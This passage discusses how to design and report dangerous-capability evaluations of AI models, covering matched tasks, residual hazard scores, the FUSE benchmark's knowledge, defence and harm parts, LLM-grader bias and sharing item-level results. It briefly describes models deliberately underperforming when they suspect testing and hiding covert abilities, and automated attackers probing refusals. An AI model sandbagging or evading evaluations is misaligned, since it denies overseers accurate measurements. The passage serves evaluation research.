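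Matching roughly doubles the number of tasks, and the comparison requires many of each kind. The standard error of the difference between 40% and 70% is about 7 points with 100 tasks of each kind, but about 15 points with 21 of each. With 21, even a 30-point gap is only just distinguishable from chance.

Even matched tasks can differ in difficulty. Repairing a flaw can be easier than exploiting it, so a gap between the two scores may reflect difficulty alone. Evaluators can check this by giving both sets of tasks to several models that don't refuse, or to human experts. They should look for models with an unusually large gap rather than interpret each gap on its own.

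Matched tasks would also miss a model that underperforms on everything once it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges, among other limitations, that models may have stronger covert abilities and may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

### What a hazard score adds

Evaluators can also compare a model's hazard score with the score that its general ability predicts. If models with the same general-ability index usually get 50% and this one gets 68%, the extra 18 points suggest that its developer has trained it on something relevant. If the typical prediction error is 9 points, the difference is twice that and worth investigating. Reporting it would help outsiders tell specialised training from ordinary progress, and would show regulators whether a new hazard test measures anything that existing benchmarks don't.

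The part of a hazard score that general ability doesn't explain is much noisier than the score itself. Suppose noise makes up 10% of the variance in a hazard score, which would be good for a benchmark, and the score correlates with general ability at 0.9. General ability then explains 81% of the variance, leaving 19%. More than half of that remainder, 10 points, is noise, and only 9 points reflect a real difference specific to the hazard. To measure this difference reliably, developers would need longer tests and general-ability scores for a wide range of models.

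The more serious objection is that people could misread the result. A difference of zero means that a model is as dangerous as expected for its general ability, which may be very dangerous. Thresholds concern a model's total ability, whatever its source, so developers should always report both the difference and the hazard score.

### Ability and refusal

A model that knows how to make a weapon and refuses to explain poses a different risk from one that doesn't know. *FUSE* measures the two separately, in three parts:

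- **Knowledge** comes from multiple-choice questions, scored with item response theory.
- **Defence** measures how well a model keeps to its rules over a conversation with an automated attacker that adapts to its replies.
- **Harm** measures how useful the model's answers would be to someone with bad intentions when it does comply, reported together with how often it doesn't.

Among the 12 commercial models, some with similar knowledge differed greatly in defence. Models with a strong defence didn't give less useful answers when they complied. Knowledge rose over time in every model family, but defence improved in only some, and the severity of the answers stayed within a range of 8.6 points.

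The correlations between the three parts ranged from 0.33 to 0.56, which the researchers take as evidence that the parts measure different things. This evidence is weak because it comes from only 12 models. The 95% interval is roughly −0.3 to 0.8 for the lowest correlation and −0.1 to 0.9 for the highest. A second set of tests, in cybersecurity, covered only three models. The better argument for keeping the parts separate is that they are meant to answer different questions.

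Suppose model A complies with 5% of harmful requests and model B complies with 40%. When they comply, A's answers have an average severity of 80 out of 100 and B's have an average of 20. Averaged over all requests, A scores 4 and B scores 8, so B currently does more harm. But if somebody steals A's weights and trains away the refusals, A's average could rise to 80. A developer therefore needs the severity score to decide how well to protect the weights, and both the severity score and the compliance rate to decide whether to release a chatbot.

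*FUSE* doesn't fully separate ability from refusal, however. Its knowledge score reflects only what a model discloses when asked directly, so a model that declined some questions would seem to know less. For one model, external filters also silently blocked up to 78.6% of the exchanges, which an evaluator could easily mistake for refusals by the model. Developers can avoid both problems by testing a version without refusal training or filters, but outsiders usually can't get one.

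Experts would also have to score at least a sample of the answers, because a language model's scores can be too high. Three human experts agreed closely with one another, but the language model that scored most of the answers gave ratings 18 to 24 points higher than theirs on a 100-point scale. Its ranking of the answers was roughly right, so the researchers use it only to compare models. Applying a threshold requires accurate absolute scores. A determined attacker may also do better than the automated one, so a good defence score is an upper limit on how well the defence will hold.

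### Sharing results for each question

Most of the analyses that revealed problems with benchmark labels required models' answers to individual questions. Nobody could have found from average scores alone that copyright requests behaved differently from the rest of HarmBench, or that some of BBQ's questions mostly measure reasoning. Outsiders could check hazard tests in the same way if developers published a table showing which models passed each item.

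A developer could publish a score matrix without publishing the questions. It could give each item a code, state which step of which hazard the item tests, and release only passes and failures. *FUSE* does something similar, with open score matrices and controlled access to the dangerous prompts and answers. Publishing the questions might help an attacker, and developers may train on them, deliberately or not.

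Companies may still object that detailed results help their competitors. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR was able to publish its overall conclusions and say where they rested on redacted material, but readers can't check the reasoning. Where publication isn't possible, several developers could give their matrices to one trusted evaluator to fit a common model, since a single company has too few language models to fit one alone.

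Even a coded matrix has some risk, because it would show attackers which model is best at a particular step. Delaying publication until safeguards are in place, or grouping the models, would reduce the risk but also make the data less useful.

### Rechecking with new models

Every prediction from a general index assumes that new models resemble old ones, and the change from GPT-4o to o3 shows how quickly that can stop being true. Refitting a factor model after each release won't help much to detect such a change, since one new row in a table of fifty hardly changes the factors. Evaluators can run a more sensitive check by writing down the predicted hazard score and its 95% interval before each test. By chance, about one score in 40 would fall above the interval. Two in a row would happen by chance in only about one of every 1,600 pairs, which would be a good reason to stop relying on the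 index until evaluators find the cause.

To keep the comparison fair, evaluators have to run some old tests on new models and some new tests on old models. This becomes difficult when companies withdraw old models or improve the tools that agents use. The check also covers only tests that somebody runs, so a developer that uses the index to skip hazard tests won't learn when the index was wrong about them. It could address this by running a random sample of the skipped tests.

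The timing of evaluations also matters, because a model can speed up AI research inside a company long before its release. According to 机器之心, Kaplan supports a waiting period of some days between finishing a new frontier model and using it for research on AI capabilities. Developers would have to run the evaluations within that period, so they would need to start the slowest ones, such as simulations with novices, on earlier versions of the model.
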